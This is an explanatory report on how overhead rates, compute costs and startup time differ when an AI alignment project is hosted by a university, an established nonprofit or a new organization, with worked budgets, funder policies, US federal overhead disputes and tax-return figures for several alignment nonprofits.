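# Overhead, compute access and startup time at universities, nonprofits and new alignment organizations

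## Three places to run an alignment project, and how to compare them

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and how to keep them under human control. Some of it needs little more than a whiteboard. Empirical projects cost more because they involve experiments on actual models, such as planting a hidden flaw in one and testing whether the usual safety training removes it. They need researchers to design the experiments, engineers to build and run them, and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI experiments run. Teams often rent these by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one chip. Many projects also pay for access to commercial models. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical AI safety projects that has since closed, listed all of these as fundable expenses. A typical project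 under that call was to last between six months and two years.

A team can run an alignment project in a university group, an established nonprofit or a new organization set up for the purpose. The choice affects how much of the money pays for research, what computing the team can use and how soon it gets results. Funders do not insist on one type of organization. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists among its winners LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and groups at Yale, MIT and Stanford.

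Many of the examples come from the rules of two funders, Coefficient Giving and the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded AI safety since 2015 and has helped its main donors give away over $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). The Alignment Project is an international fund that began in July 2025. According to its home page, UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, it awarded more than £27 million in its first round but is now closed and unlikely to run in a similar form in 2026.

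### Who employs the staff, signs the contracts and holds the money

The host is the legal body that receives the grant and employs the researchers. For a university group, the host is the university. The professor may have written the proposal and picked the team, but the university runs the payroll, signs the agreement with the funder through its research office, and holds the money. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), notes in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Indirect Costs* that the recipient of a US federal grant is the institution, not the investigator. The Alignment Project works in much the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires the person who applies to have authority to start the process on the organization's behalf.

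An established nonprofit is an independent organization that already has a payroll, a set of accounts and usually several projects under way. It employs the researchers, signs contracts and receives the grant in its own name. The US federal grant rules, eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024), define a nonprofit organization as one that works mainly for scientific, educational, charitable or similar purposes in the public interest, puts its net proceeds back into its operations, and is not an institution of higher education.

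A new organization has the same jobs to do but no staff to do them on the first day. The founders have to register a legal body, open a bank account and set up payroll before they can pay a researcher. Funders are also warier. Open Philanthropy warned applicants in 2025 that grants to start a research organization would need more due diligence and face a higher bar than its other grants. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes the costs of company registration, legal fees for incorporation, opening a bank account and the website, so founders must find that money elsewhere. The Alignment Project also normally pays monthly in arrears, and while a university can easily cover a month of salaries, a new organization may have no money to do so.

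A team hosted inside another charity falls between the established nonprofit and the new organization. The charity acts as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering money for a project that has no tax-exempt body of its own. *The Models*, a summary from a handbook on fiscal sponsorship, calls the fullest version Model A. Under Model A, the project has no separate legal existence, and the sponsor generally employs any paid staff and pays the bills directly. The sponsor also has the final say over operations and owns the project's assets, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). The researchers may therefore feel that they are starting something new, even though their project is legally part of an established nonprofit.

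### Why two percentages can describe the same overhead

Direct costs are those the host can assign to one project, such as researchers' pay and rented computing. Indirect costs, or overhead, support many projects at once. Berg's examples are heating and cleaning the laboratories, managing grants, and the wear and tear on buildings. Under the federal definition, a cost is indirect if it serves a common purpose and assigning it to separate projects would take effort out of proportion to the result.

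That leaves room for judgment. Under the Alignment Project's rules, a project manager who directly supports the research can count as a direct cost, while other back-office staff belong in overhead. But if a new organization has only one project, its part-time accountant serves only that project, so it could reasonably enter the accountant's pay as a direct cost. It could then report an indirect-cost rate of zero while still paying an accountant. A comparison between hosts therefore has to start from the full cost of running the project, including the operations staff (the people who handle payroll, accounts, contracts, hiring, visas and offices), whether they are counted as direct costs or overhead.

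Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates and Recovery* (2026), which two university associations commissioned, similarly concludes that private contractors have so much freedom in classifying costs as direct or indirect that their rates are not comparable even with one another. The associations had an interest in defending university overhead, but the accounting point still holds.

Even where two hosts sort their costs identically, the percentages they quote may measure different things. The indirect-cost rate is overhead as a percentage of direct costs, or of the part of them on which the host may charge overhead. That part is the base. The overhead share is overhead as a percentage of the whole grant. One converts into the other like this:

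overhead share = (rate × base) ÷ (direct costs + rate × base)

If the base includes all direct costs, the formula for overhead's share of the grant simplifies to rate ÷ (1 + rate). Overhead at a 10% rate is then 0.10 ÷ 1.10, or 9.1% of the grant, and at a 55% rate it is 0.55 ÷ 1.55, or 35.5%. The share is always lower than the rate, and the gap widens as the rate rises, so the difference hardly matters for a foundation's 10% rate but matters a great deal for the rates US universities negotiate with the federal government.

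The base, meaning the costs the rate applies to, can widen the gap further. US federal rules call it modified total direct costs and exclude equipment, tuition remission and the part of each subaward (money passed to another organization for part of the work) above $50,000, among other things. Those rules still apply in early December 2026 because the White House has to wait until mid-December to finalize its rewrite of federal grant rules, according to *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026). Berg works through a project with $300,000 of direct costs, of which $90,000 is equipment outside the base. A 55% rate applies to the remaining $210,000 and yields $115,500, which is 27.8% of the $415,500 total, compared with 35.5% if all the direct costs were in the base.

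Policymakers have confused indirect costs as a share of total spending with the indirect-cost rate. A notice posted on the NIH website in February 2025, which courts later blocked, would have capped indirect-cost rates at 15%. It compared an "average indirect cost rate" of 27% to 28% with rates above 50% at many organizations, implying that those organizations charged double the norm. But the first figure was a share of total spending, and the second was a percentage of the direct costs included in the base. Berg rightly calls this an "apples vs. hummingbirds" comparison. A 50% rate on all direct costs is only 33.3% of total spending, and excluding some costs from the base lowers that share further.

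Different kinds of organization can have similar indirect costs when these are measured the same way. Attain Partners cite a 1996 study by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in which indirect costs averaged 31% of total research costs at seven universities, 33% at 13 federal laboratories and 36% at 13 companies. The study is thirty years old and included no alignment nonprofits, so it can't be used to estimate what one would charge today. It does show that much of an apparent difference between organizations may come from the choice of measure.

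### One project, and two ways to fix the grant

This report applies these percentages to a one-year reference project with $1,000,000 of direct costs: $600,000 for staff, $250,000 for rented computing and $150,000 for everything else. These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not an average of real budgets.

A funder can set the size of a grant to this project in two ways. It can agree to the direct costs and add overhead on top, so a higher overhead rate makes the grant larger. With $1,000,000 in direct costs, the grant is $1,100,000 at a 10% rate and $1,550,000 at 55%. Or the funder can fix the total and let the host take overhead out of it, so a higher rate leaves less for research. If the total is $1,000,000, $909,091 is left for direct costs at 10% and $645,161 at 55%.

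That last figure leaves the team $45,161 for computing and everything else if it spends $600,000 to keep all its staff, instead of the $400,000 it had planned. In practice it would have to let people go or run a different project.

The table applies both methods to the reference project under five sets of terms. The first two rows assume the base includes all direct costs, and the last column keeps the project's mix of spending the same.

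| Overhead terms | Overhead added to $1,000,000 of direct costs | Whole grant | Overhead share | Direct costs within a $1,000,000 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of direct costs | $100,000 | $1,100,000 | 9.1% | $909,091 |
| 55% of direct costs | $550,000 | $1,550,000 | 35.5% | $645,161 |
| 20% of staff costs | $120,000 | $1,120,000 | 10.7% | $892,857 |
| 10% of the whole grant | $111,111 | $1,111,111 | 10.0% | $900,000 |
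| 15% of the whole grant | $176,471 | $1,176,471 | 15.0% | $850,000 |

The third row is one option the Alignment Project gives applicants, who may instead claim no overhead or submit their own calculation for review. Its 20% rate applies only to staff pay, so on this project it adds only $20,000 more than the 10% rate in the first row. The difference would be much bigger for a project that spent nearly everything on salaries. The last two rows are the usual range of fees for full fiscal sponsorship. According to Northeastern University School of Law, sponsors charge these fees on donations or revenue, so a 10% fee is a share of the total and equals 11.1% of direct costs.

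Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits overhead at universities to 10% of direct costs and illustrates the limit with two requests. A $110 grant with $10 of overhead is acceptable, since $10 is 10% of the remaining $100. A $100 grant with $10 of overhead exceeds the limit, because the direct costs are only $90 and the rate is about 11%. An applicant who budgets 10% of the total grant for overhead will therefore exceed the limit.

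The Alignment Project's usual funding range of £50,000 to £1 million covers both eligible research costs and eligible overhead. For a project near the upper limit, each pound spent on overhead therefore reduces the research budget by a pound, unless the funders agree to give more.

### When the clock starts and stops

The comparison covers time as well as money. Time to first result is the number of months from the decision to fund or found a project to its first public research output. It depends heavily on the start date chosen.

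The first round of the Alignment Project shows how much the choice of starting date changes the time to a first paper. Applications opened on 30 July 2025, and the institute planned to give its decisions between 5 and 19 November. Successful applicants then had two weeks to sign the funding agreement, and work was to start within two weeks of that. Suppose a team was accepted on 19 November, received the agreement the same day, used all the time allowed and published its first paper on 30 August 2026. That same paper took 13 months counting from the opening of the call, a little over nine from the decision, and a little over eight from the latest planned start, 17 December.

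Awards can also come later than planned, or at least be announced later. The UK government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, three months after the last planned decision date. Applicants may well have heard earlier, which is another reason not to use a press release as the starting point.

A fair comparison of startup times counts from the decision to start the project. That is the day a funder commits the money, or for a founder it may be the day they resolve to go ahead, which could be long before any funder agrees. Either date works if the same one is used for all three hosts. A university group might instead count from the arrival of a new doctoral student, and a new organization from its first hire, but these later dates would make both look faster by leaving out months of waiting that result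 from the choice of host.

The choice of end point also affects the comparison. A nonprofit may put a short write-up on its website as soon as the experiment works, while a university group may hold back the same finding until it has a full conference paper. Measuring the nonprofit's time to its write-up and the university group's time to the printed proceedings would partly measure publishing habits. Using the first public version of comparable work for both, whether a preprint or a detailed post with the experimental results, removes much of the problem, though someone still has to judge what is comparable.

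## How much of a grant a university takes as overhead

A US university could add $550,000 or $100,000 in overhead to the reference project, even with the same people, work and building. To calculate the amount, a funder or founder looks up the university's negotiated rate, works out the base it applies to, subtracts whatever the rules exclude, and then applies any limit the funder sets. That limit often affects the amount more than the rate, base and exclusions do.

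### Where a rate like 55% comes from

A US university arrives at its negotiated rate by adding up a past year's indirect costs, working out how much of them supported research, and dividing that amount by the base for the same year. If the indirect costs of research came to $110 million and the base to $200 million, the rate would be 55%. Federal officials, usually from the Department of Health and Human Services or the Office of Naval Research, check the figures and negotiate over them. The agreed rate normally holds for several years.

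According to Zhang (2026), *Congress Pushes Back on Trump Indirect Cost Caps*, some universities have overhead rates of 60% or more, and the lowest rate any university may use is 15%. In early 2025 the rate for on-campus research was 69% at Harvard, 67.5% at Yale, 59% at MIT and 54% at Stanford. Universities renegotiate their rates, so a budget should use the one in the current agreement, which the research office normally posts online. If overhead applies to all of the reference project's costs, a 69% rate adds $150,000 more than a 54% rate.

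Overhead is officially called facilities and administrative (F&A) costs, and the rate has a part for each. Facilities covers buildings, utilities, maintenance and libraries. Administration covers the president's office, the accountants, the grants office and the department's own administrators. Since 1991 federal rules have capped the administrative part at 26% of the base, but they don't cap the facilities part. A university whose administrative costs are 32% of the base therefore recovers only 26%.

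At a university with a 55% rate, then, at least 29 points must be for facilities. On the reference project, that is at least $290,000 for facilities and at most $260,000 for administration. The rate is an average over all the university's research, so an alignment team that mostly needs desks, meeting rooms and a good network connection pays the same percentage as chemists whose laboratories need expensive ventilation.

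Most universities have a lower rate for off-campus work, which leaves out most of the facilities part. At 26%, the overhead on the reference project would be $260,000. To qualify, the team generally has to do most of its work in space the university does not own. The grant usually pays the rent on that space as a direct cost, which reduces the saving.

### What the university leaves out of the base

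Of the costs excluded from the base, equipment matters most to a team that needs a lot of computing. Under the current federal rules, equipment means an item that lasts more than a year and costs at least $10,000, or the university's own threshold if that is lower. A server full of GPUs would qualify, but a $2,000 graphics card bought on its own would not.

Overhead therefore depends on whether the team rents computing or buys servers. If the team rents $250,000 of computing and the university treats it as an ordinary service, all $1,000,000 is in the base, and overhead at 55% is $550,000. If the team spends the same $250,000 on servers that count as equipment, the base falls to $750,000 and the overhead to $412,500. The difference is $137,500, more than half the computing budget.

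That encourages researchers to buy machines, even when buying isn't the best choice. Servers need a room, power, cooling and someone to maintain them, and a one-year project may not use them long enough to justify the price. The accounting rules were written when laboratories bought their instruments, and they suit rented computing poorly. A dollar spent on a cloud provider's GPUs costs the grant $1.55 at such a university, even though the provider supplies the building and the electricity.

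Some universities exempt cloud computing from overhead, either by policy or by a waiver for particular contracts. An exemption for the whole computing budget would save the reference project the same $137,500 without a purchase. Practice varies, so before submitting the budget, the team should find out from the research office how it treats the exact service the team plans to use. A policy written for rented servers may not cover access to a commercial model through its developer's interface.

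Universities charge overhead on a doctoral student's stipend but not on the tuition that the grant pays for the student. If $50,000 of the reference project's staff budget were tuition, the university would charge $27,500 less in overhead at a 55% rate. The project would also have $50,000 less for pay, so a low overhead bill on a project with many students is a poor measure of how much research the money buys.

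The lead university charges overhead on only the first $50,000 of each subaward. If the team passes $150,000 of its budget to a collaborator at another university, the remaining $100,000 is excluded from the base, so the base is $900,000 and the lead university's overhead is $495,000. The collaborator's university will also charge overhead, which comes out of the $150,000. A project split among several universities can therefore pay overhead twice on the first $50,000 of each subaward.

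### What funders agree to pay

All of this determines the overhead charge when a federal agency such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays the negotiated rate, but private funders mostly set their own terms.

Coefficient Giving limits universities' overhead to 10% of total direct costs, or $100,000 on the reference project. Those costs include equipment, so buying servers instead of renting them, which saved $137,500 under a negotiated rate, doesn't change the maximum here. The policy also bars the main grantee from charging overhead on money it transfers to subgrantees or subcontractors. If $150,000 went to a collaborator, the limit would apply to the remaining $850,000 and allow $85,000. A cloud provider would ordinarily be a supplier, not a subcontractor, but this is worth confirming in advance when a quarter of the budget is going to one company.

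The Alignment Project's *Cost Guidance*, written for the 2025 round, says processing will be much faster for successful applicants who claim overhead at 20% of labour costs ($120,000 in this example), because that option needs no further paperwork. This rate gives more overhead than 10% of direct costs whenever staff account for more than half of the budget. A project that spent $250,000 on people and $750,000 on computing would get only $50,000 from it.

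A university with high overhead has a reason to submit its own calculation instead. The Alignment Project may not accept the university's negotiated rate, because it limits overhead to costs that directly affect and support the funded project, and its staff review the amount. Only the host, not a partner university, can claim overhead. The guidance was based on projects lasting four to six months and excluded capital spending for long-term use. Smaller equipment purchases were eligible, less any resale value at the end of the project, but a team might not be able to buy a large server with the grant.

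Public funders in Europe use other formulas. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, normally adds a flat 25% to eligible direct costs, excluding subcontracting. On a budget like the reference project's, that comes to $250,000. Universities don't negotiate the rate based on their actual costs, so those with expensive buildings get the same 25% as everyone else.

UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder in Britain, has normally paid 80% of a project's "full economic cost", which includes the project's share of buildings and administration. The university calculates this cost and pays the other 20% itself. If the full cost were the equivalent of $1,550,000, the grant would be $1,240,000 and the university would have to find $310,000. There is no separate limit on overhead, and the university also pays a fifth of the researchers' salaries, at least on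 paper.

### The dispute over a flat 15% federal rate

Soon after the NIH announced its 15% cap in February 2025, the Department of Energy, the NSF and the Department of Defense announced their own caps. If overhead were charged on all of the reference project's direct costs, a 15% rate would bring the university $150,000 instead of $550,000.

Universities, states and research associations sued. A federal district court permanently blocked the NIH cap in April 2025, and courts also stopped the other three, so the negotiated rates stayed in force. In January 2026 the Court of Appeals for the First Circuit unanimously upheld the NIH ruling, finding that the cap violated the agency's own regulations and a provision Congress had attached to its funding. According to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case*, the government let the 90-day deadline for appealing to the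 Supreme Court pass in April 2026, gave no public reason, and dropped its appeals in the other cases too. FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, welcomed the result.

The provision the court relied on dates from the first Trump administration's 2017 proposal to cap NIH overhead, which Congress has since used its annual spending laws to prevent. For fiscal 2026, Congress extended the protection to other agencies. According to APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), a compilation of the wording by an association of public universities, the NSF, NASA and the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Defense must apply negotiated rates as they did in fiscal 2024, and the NIH must follow its practice from the third quarter of fiscal 2017.

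Those laws covered the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. Congress did not pass full-year bills in time, but it passed a stopgap that funds the government until 11 December. The president signed it on 2 September, according to AAMC's *President Signs Continuing Resolution Extending FY26 Funding to December*. The stopgap also continues the ban on unilateral changes to overhead rates, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). As of early December 2026, the negotiated rates still stand, but the broadest protection for them expires in less than a week.

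The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 again includes the 15% cap, but Congress has shown little support for it. The Senate's draft bills would keep the fiscal 2024 rates, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an advocacy group's analysis from 19 November. The House bills for the NSF and the Department of Energy repeat the existing protection. For the NIH, COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), written for a consortium of social science associations, found that the House again rejected the 15% cap. But the bill would also modify the longstanding overhead language, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY 2027 HHS Spending Bill* from the AAMC, the medical schools' association. That language has stopped such caps in court, so changing it could weaken the protection even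 though the House opposes this particular cap.

A flat cap would still face obstacles if the stopgap lapsed without a replacement. The First Circuit based its decision partly on the NIH's own regulations, which do not expire with a spending bill. The annual defense policy act also places the Department of Defense under a separate ban, which has no end date and lasts until the department certifies that it has worked out an alternative with the research community, that the new model has reduced rates for all affected universities and nonprofits, and that they will have enough time to adjust.

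On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rewrite of the federal grant rules. The proposal left rate negotiation alone, citing Congress's intervention earlier in the year, according to Greenberg Traurig's law firm summary, *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*. But the proposal tells agencies to prefer the applicant with the lower indirect-cost rate when all else is equal. *OMB Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance* (2026), a briefing by COGR, AAU and APLU, three university associations that oppose the rule, also describes costs that federal grants would no longer cover automatically. Publication fees would need either a law requiring them or the agency's advance approval, and conference travel would need express approval. These limits would affect AI teams that present most of their work at conferences. The rule cannot become final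 while the stopgap lasts.

It is hard to say how often two research proposals are equal in everything but overhead. A preference for lower overhead could still make the comparison somewhat less fair, because it favors whichever applicant has classified more of its support costs as direct costs.

University associations have proposed replacing the present system with the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. As Zhang describes it, universities would no longer negotiate a rate. They would charge each project for the support it uses, such as regulatory compliance, information services and facilities, mostly in dollar amounts. They would list charges for institution-wide functions, such as personnel and purchasing, separately, and these could not exceed 15% of the total award.

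If the reference project needed $200,000 of project-specific support, direct costs and support would total $1,200,000. If the university then charged the full 15% of the total award for general operations, the award would be $1,200,000 ÷ 0.85, or about $1,412,000, including about $212,000 for general operations. All support would then come to about $412,000, compared with $550,000 under the 55% rate. The $200,000 is an assumption, and a team that needs neither a laboratory nor an ethics review might need much less. That makes the model appealing for computational work, although it requires more bookkeeping on every project.

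FABBS reported that the associations want Congress to enact FAIR across the government with a two-year transition, and to keep the present system until the new one works. Senator Shelley Moore Capito endorsed the model in April, according to Roll Call's *Senators spurn budget request for NIH overhead cost cap* (2026). So far, Congress has only told agencies to discuss it. COSSA found that the House's report on its health bill refers to continuing dialogue but gives no path to a new model. A project budget for 2027 therefore can't rely on FAIR being in force.

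### Who pays when the funder does not

With a 10% limit on overhead, a university looks like a bargain, because the reference project costs the funder $1,100,000 and the university provides offices, payroll, lawyers and a grants department for $100,000 of that. The table compares what the university would receive under several terms with what it would receive at its negotiated rate of 55%.

| Terms for the reference project | Overhead paid | Overhead at the 55% rate | Difference |
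|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated rate, computing rented | $550,000 | $550,000 | $0 |
| Negotiated rate, computing bought as equipment | $412,500 | $412,500 | $0 |
| Flat 15%, computing rented | $150,000 | $550,000 | $400,000 |
| Alignment Project, 20% of labour costs | $120,000 | $550,000 | $430,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, computing rented | $100,000 | $550,000 | $450,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, computing bought as equipment | $100,000 | $412,500 | $312,500 |

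Universities call the difference under-recovery. They cover it with money not tied to a particular purpose, such as tuition, endowment income, unrestricted gifts or, at public universities, state funding. Some ask the professor's department or school to contribute, in which case a department head may have to agree before the application goes out.

The $450,000 in the table probably overstates what the university loses by accepting the grant, because the negotiated rate measures average cost. The university already has a building and a payroll system, so one more team of four or five people adds far less overhead than the 55% rate implies. If the university has empty desks, even a 10% rate may more than cover the added cost. But a university that fills a building with such grants will eventually need another building, and 10% overhead will not pay for it.

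The NIH's February 2025 notice on the 15% rate cited an analysis of 72 universities, of which 67 were willing to accept some research grants that paid no overhead. Only three insisted on their full federal rate. The NIH took this as a sign that the federal government was paying too much. The analysis is good evidence that universities rarely refuse a grant over its overhead terms, so a private funder with a published limit can expect most of them to agree. But it is weak evidence about what research costs, because a university can afford to take a foundation's grant at 0% or 10% partly because federal grants at 55% help maintain the building.

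For the same reason, the federal dispute matters to a private funder of alignment research even though its own terms would not change. If federal agencies paid only 15% overhead, universities would have less money to cover the overhead that other funders' grants leave unpaid. They might become more selective about which of those grants they accept, or ask for more of their costs up front.

Universities can already charge some support costs directly to a grant, because Coefficient Giving's 10% limit on indirect costs applies only to costs that the university has not tied to the project. Suppose a project has $1,000,000 in direct costs, and the university adds $80,000 for a project manager and $40,000 for office space and technical support used only by the team. Direct costs rise to $1,120,000, the limit allows $112,000 in indirect costs, and the grant becomes $1,232,000. The university receives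 $232,000 for support instead of $100,000, while its indirect-cost rate stays at 10%.

This is proper if the team uses the manager and the space and the funder has agreed to the budget. But federal rules bar a university from charging a cost directly to one grant while also counting the same cost in the overhead it recovers from others. In practice, that makes it easier to bill for a newly hired project manager than for a tenth of the existing department accountant's time. A funder who wants to know what a university project will cost should therefore check which items in the direct budget a research office would normally supply, since the overhead percentage doesn't include them.

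COGR, AAU and APLU list animal care, compliance, cybersecurity, research security, facilities and grants administration among the functions that overhead supports. An alignment team has no use for some of these, such as animal care, but it does need people to check contracts, run payroll, arrange visas, keep the network secure and produce accounts that satisfy the funder. A university already has these people when the team starts, and under a 10% limit on overhead the funder pays only part of their cost. A nonprofit or new organization has to rent an office and hire or contract for the same work, usually without an endowment, so the budget it sends to the funder includes the full cost.

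## What a nonprofit spends on administration

Few nonprofits publish an overhead rate, but a funder can work one out from a nonprofit's annual tax return, Form 990. US charities with $200,000 or more in revenue generally have to file the full form, which is public. It breaks down spending for the whole organization, so the rate is an average across all its work and doesn't show the cost of any one project.

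### How to read the tax return

The most useful page is the statement of functional expenses. It lists spending by type, such as pay, rent and travel, and divides each line among three columns. Program expenses cover the work the charity exists to do, which here is mostly research. Management expenses cover running the organization, including accounting, personnel, board meetings and general legal advice. Fundraising expenses include the time staff spend applying to foundations for grants.

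The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of superhuman AI, reported spending $6,508,701 in 2024 in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). This included $5,007,867 for programs, $1,478,404 for management and $22,430 for fundraising. Management was therefore 22.7% of total spending and 29.5% of program expenses. A funder can compare the second percentage with a university's overhead rate.

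Dividing expenses among the columns requires judgment. A chief executive may spend the morning on experiments and the afternoon on a lease. Charity Navigator, a charity-rating organization, explains that charities split that salary among the columns. MIRI's management decides its allocations and bases those for salaries on estimates of each employee's time and effort, according to the *Independent Auditors' Report* (2025).

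FAR.AI, a technical research nonprofit that also runs a shared office in Berkeley, seems to use a formula to divide its expenses. Its 2024 return, republished by the website Siviq, lists 22.5% of each of officers' pay, other salaries, payroll taxes and benefits as management expenses. It lists 67.4% of legal fees and the same share of accounting fees that way. Such a formula is a reasonable way to save bookkeeping, but the resulting management share is only as accurate as the estimate behind the 22.5%.

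### Four alignment nonprofits in 2024

The table adds Redwood Research and METR. Redwood studies how people could manage AI systems that act against human interests, and its figures also come from Siviq. METR measures what advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* gives METR's total spending, and GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* puts the program share at 84%. The other 16% covers administration and any fundraising. Neither source gives a headcount.

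| Organization, 2024 return | Total spending | Management share | Rate on program costs | Rate without grants to others | Employees | Spending per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $2,922,498 | 9.4% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 6 | $487,083 |
| MIRI | $6,508,701 | 22.7% | 29.5% | 31.3% | 28 | $232,454 |
| METR | $8,234,524 | about 16% | about 19% | – | – | – |
| FAR.AI | $8,602,996 | 12.6% | 14.4% | 17.9% | 22 | $391,045 |

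The fifth column leaves out money that the nonprofit passed to other organizations or people, because sending a grant takes much less administration than running a project of the same size. FAR.AI gave away $1,460,000 in 2024. Redwood transferred $679,955 in cash and building improvements to Constellation, a research center that used to be part of Redwood. Universities also leave most of a large subaward out of the base for their overhead rates, so this column is the fairer one to compare with those rates.

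Spending per employee is a rough figure. The form counts everyone on the payroll at any time in the year, so Redwood's six employees include a researcher who left in July. It leaves out contractors, and FAR.AI spent $972,870 on outside services other than legal and accounting work. Without the grants, spending per employee falls to $373,757 at Redwood and $324,682 at FAR.AI.

The returns are also old by the time they are available. MIRI signed its 2024 return in November 2025, and 2024 was still the latest year listed on FAR.AI's page *We are committed to transparency*. Spending can change a lot in that time. Redwood's fell from $12.6 million in 2023 to $2.9 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

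A single year's management share of spending can mislead, even when the organization is stable. MIRI's auditors put management at $871,300 in 2023 and $1,450,823 in 2024, a rise of 67%, while total spending fell by 8%. A funder who saw only the 2023 accounts would have estimated a management share of 12.3%, about half the 2024 share. Total rent barely changed, so higher rent can't explain the increase, but a change in how MIRI divided rent between management and other categories could. The auditors' 2024 management figure is $27,581 lower than the one on the tax return because they subtract investment fees from investment income instead of counting them as an expense.

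### What the rates still leave out

A university's negotiated rate includes its buildings, while a nonprofit's reported management costs may or may not include its office. MIRI counted $366,993 of its $404,842 in rent and occupancy costs as management, while FAR.AI's return on Siviq lists all but $244 of its $517,275 under programs. If both had counted all their rent and occupancy costs as overhead, MIRI's rate without grants would be 32.3% and FAR.AI's 28.9%, narrowing the gap between them from 13 points to about three.

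That probably overcorrects for FAR.AI, which runs a shared office for 40 to 50 members from various organizations as one of its programs. At least some of the rent is therefore a program expense, as FAR.AI reported.

Excluding building costs allows a comparison of administration alone. Moving MIRI's management rent into programs lowers its rate to 21.8%, and FAR.AI's rate, which includes almost no rent, is 17.9%. Both are below the 26% cap on the administrative part of a university's rate. On this evidence, the nonprofits' administration is somewhat cheaper than a large university's, but by much less than a comparison with the full 55% would suggest.

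How a nonprofit classifies management time affects its overhead rate as much as rent does. Redwood counted all its salaries as program expenses, including the chief executive's, yet it counted 28% of its payroll taxes as management expenses. If it had also assigned 22.5% of salaries to management, as FAR.AI did, about $167,000 would have moved from program to management expenses, and its rate would have been 24.6% instead of 14.0%. Redwood's choice may still be fair, because the chief executive of a six-person organization can effectively be a full-time researcher, and Redwood also had an unpaid secretary-treasurer who worked four hours a week.

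Computing lowers the rate because it adds a lot to program costs and very little to the accountant's work. Redwood paid three suppliers a total of $623,121 for rented processors and access to OpenAI's models, and without those bills its rate would be 20.5%. A university normally charges its full overhead rate on rented computing. Its overhead also includes central network and security staff, while a nonprofit's engineers may look after the cloud accounts themselves and be counted as research staff.

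A nonprofit's tax return can leave out some of the help it receives. The Alignment Research Center, a small research nonprofit, reported $66,262 of management expenses out of $1,425,170 in 2022, or 4.6%. But its audited accounts included another $541,548 of expenses that were not on the return, according to Siviq. Such gaps often come from donated services and free premises, which a new project could not count on getting.

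### The 15% federal default

A nonprofit can negotiate an overhead rate for federal grants, as universities do. The 26% cap on universities' administrative costs would not apply, since no other federal grantees have such a cap, according to the University of California's *Challenges to Full-Cost Recovery*. But negotiating takes a detailed proposal and months of an accountant's time, which is hard to justify for one grant.

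A nonprofit without a negotiated indirect cost rate can use a default rate, which has been 15% since 1 October 2024 and was 10% before that. It doesn't have to document its actual indirect costs, but it must use the default rate for all its federal awards. The rate is applied to modified total direct costs, the same base universities use.

If the whole $1,000,000 of the reference project is in the base, a nonprofit would receive $150,000 for overhead at the default rate, compared with $100,000 at the old rate. That would roughly cover administration at Redwood's reported rate of 14.0%. Administration would cost $179,000 at FAR.AI's rate and $313,000 at MIRI's. Private funders don't have to follow the federal rate, but a nonprofit can cite it when a foundation offers 10%.

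### Project grants, general support and the starvation cycle

A private funder can give a project grant, which pays for agreed work and often limits overhead, or general support, which pays for the organization as a whole. The organization's managers decide whether to spend general support on a researcher, an accountant or next year's rent. It has no overhead limit because there is no project budget to measure overhead against.

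The difference matters when a project grant pays less than the project costs. Suppose a nonprofit's true rate is 20% and a funder adds 10% to the reference project. The grant is $1,100,000 and the full cost is $1,200,000, so the nonprofit has to cover the remaining $100,000 from general support or savings. A university can draw on tuition and endowment income, but a nonprofit depends on what its donors have left unrestricted, which is listed on the Form 990 balance sheet. At the end of 2024, all of Redwood's $6.5 million in net assets was unrestricted, while donors had restricted $14.8 million of FAR.AI's $22.5 million.

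Coefficient Giving's published 10% limit applies to universities and community colleges. The policy sets no percentage for other nonprofits, so a nonprofit applicant should budget its real administrative costs and discuss them rather than assume it can ask for at most 10%.

*The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard, 2009) describes a cycle in which funders expect unrealistically low overhead and pay too little for it. Nonprofits respond by cutting back on accounting, training and computer systems, and by reporting less overhead than they have. Funders see the low figures and conclude that their expectations were right. At four youth organizations, reported overhead was 13% to 22% while actual overhead was 17% to 35%.

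Data from a larger sample are consistent with the findings from these four organizations. Jesse Lecy and Elizabeth Searing examined 25 years of nonprofit tax returns in *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (2015) and found that reported overhead had fallen. Reported administrative spending fell sharply, while fundraising spending rose somewhat. The returns alone can't distinguish real cuts from bookkeeping that understates overhead, and the starvation cycle theory predicts both.

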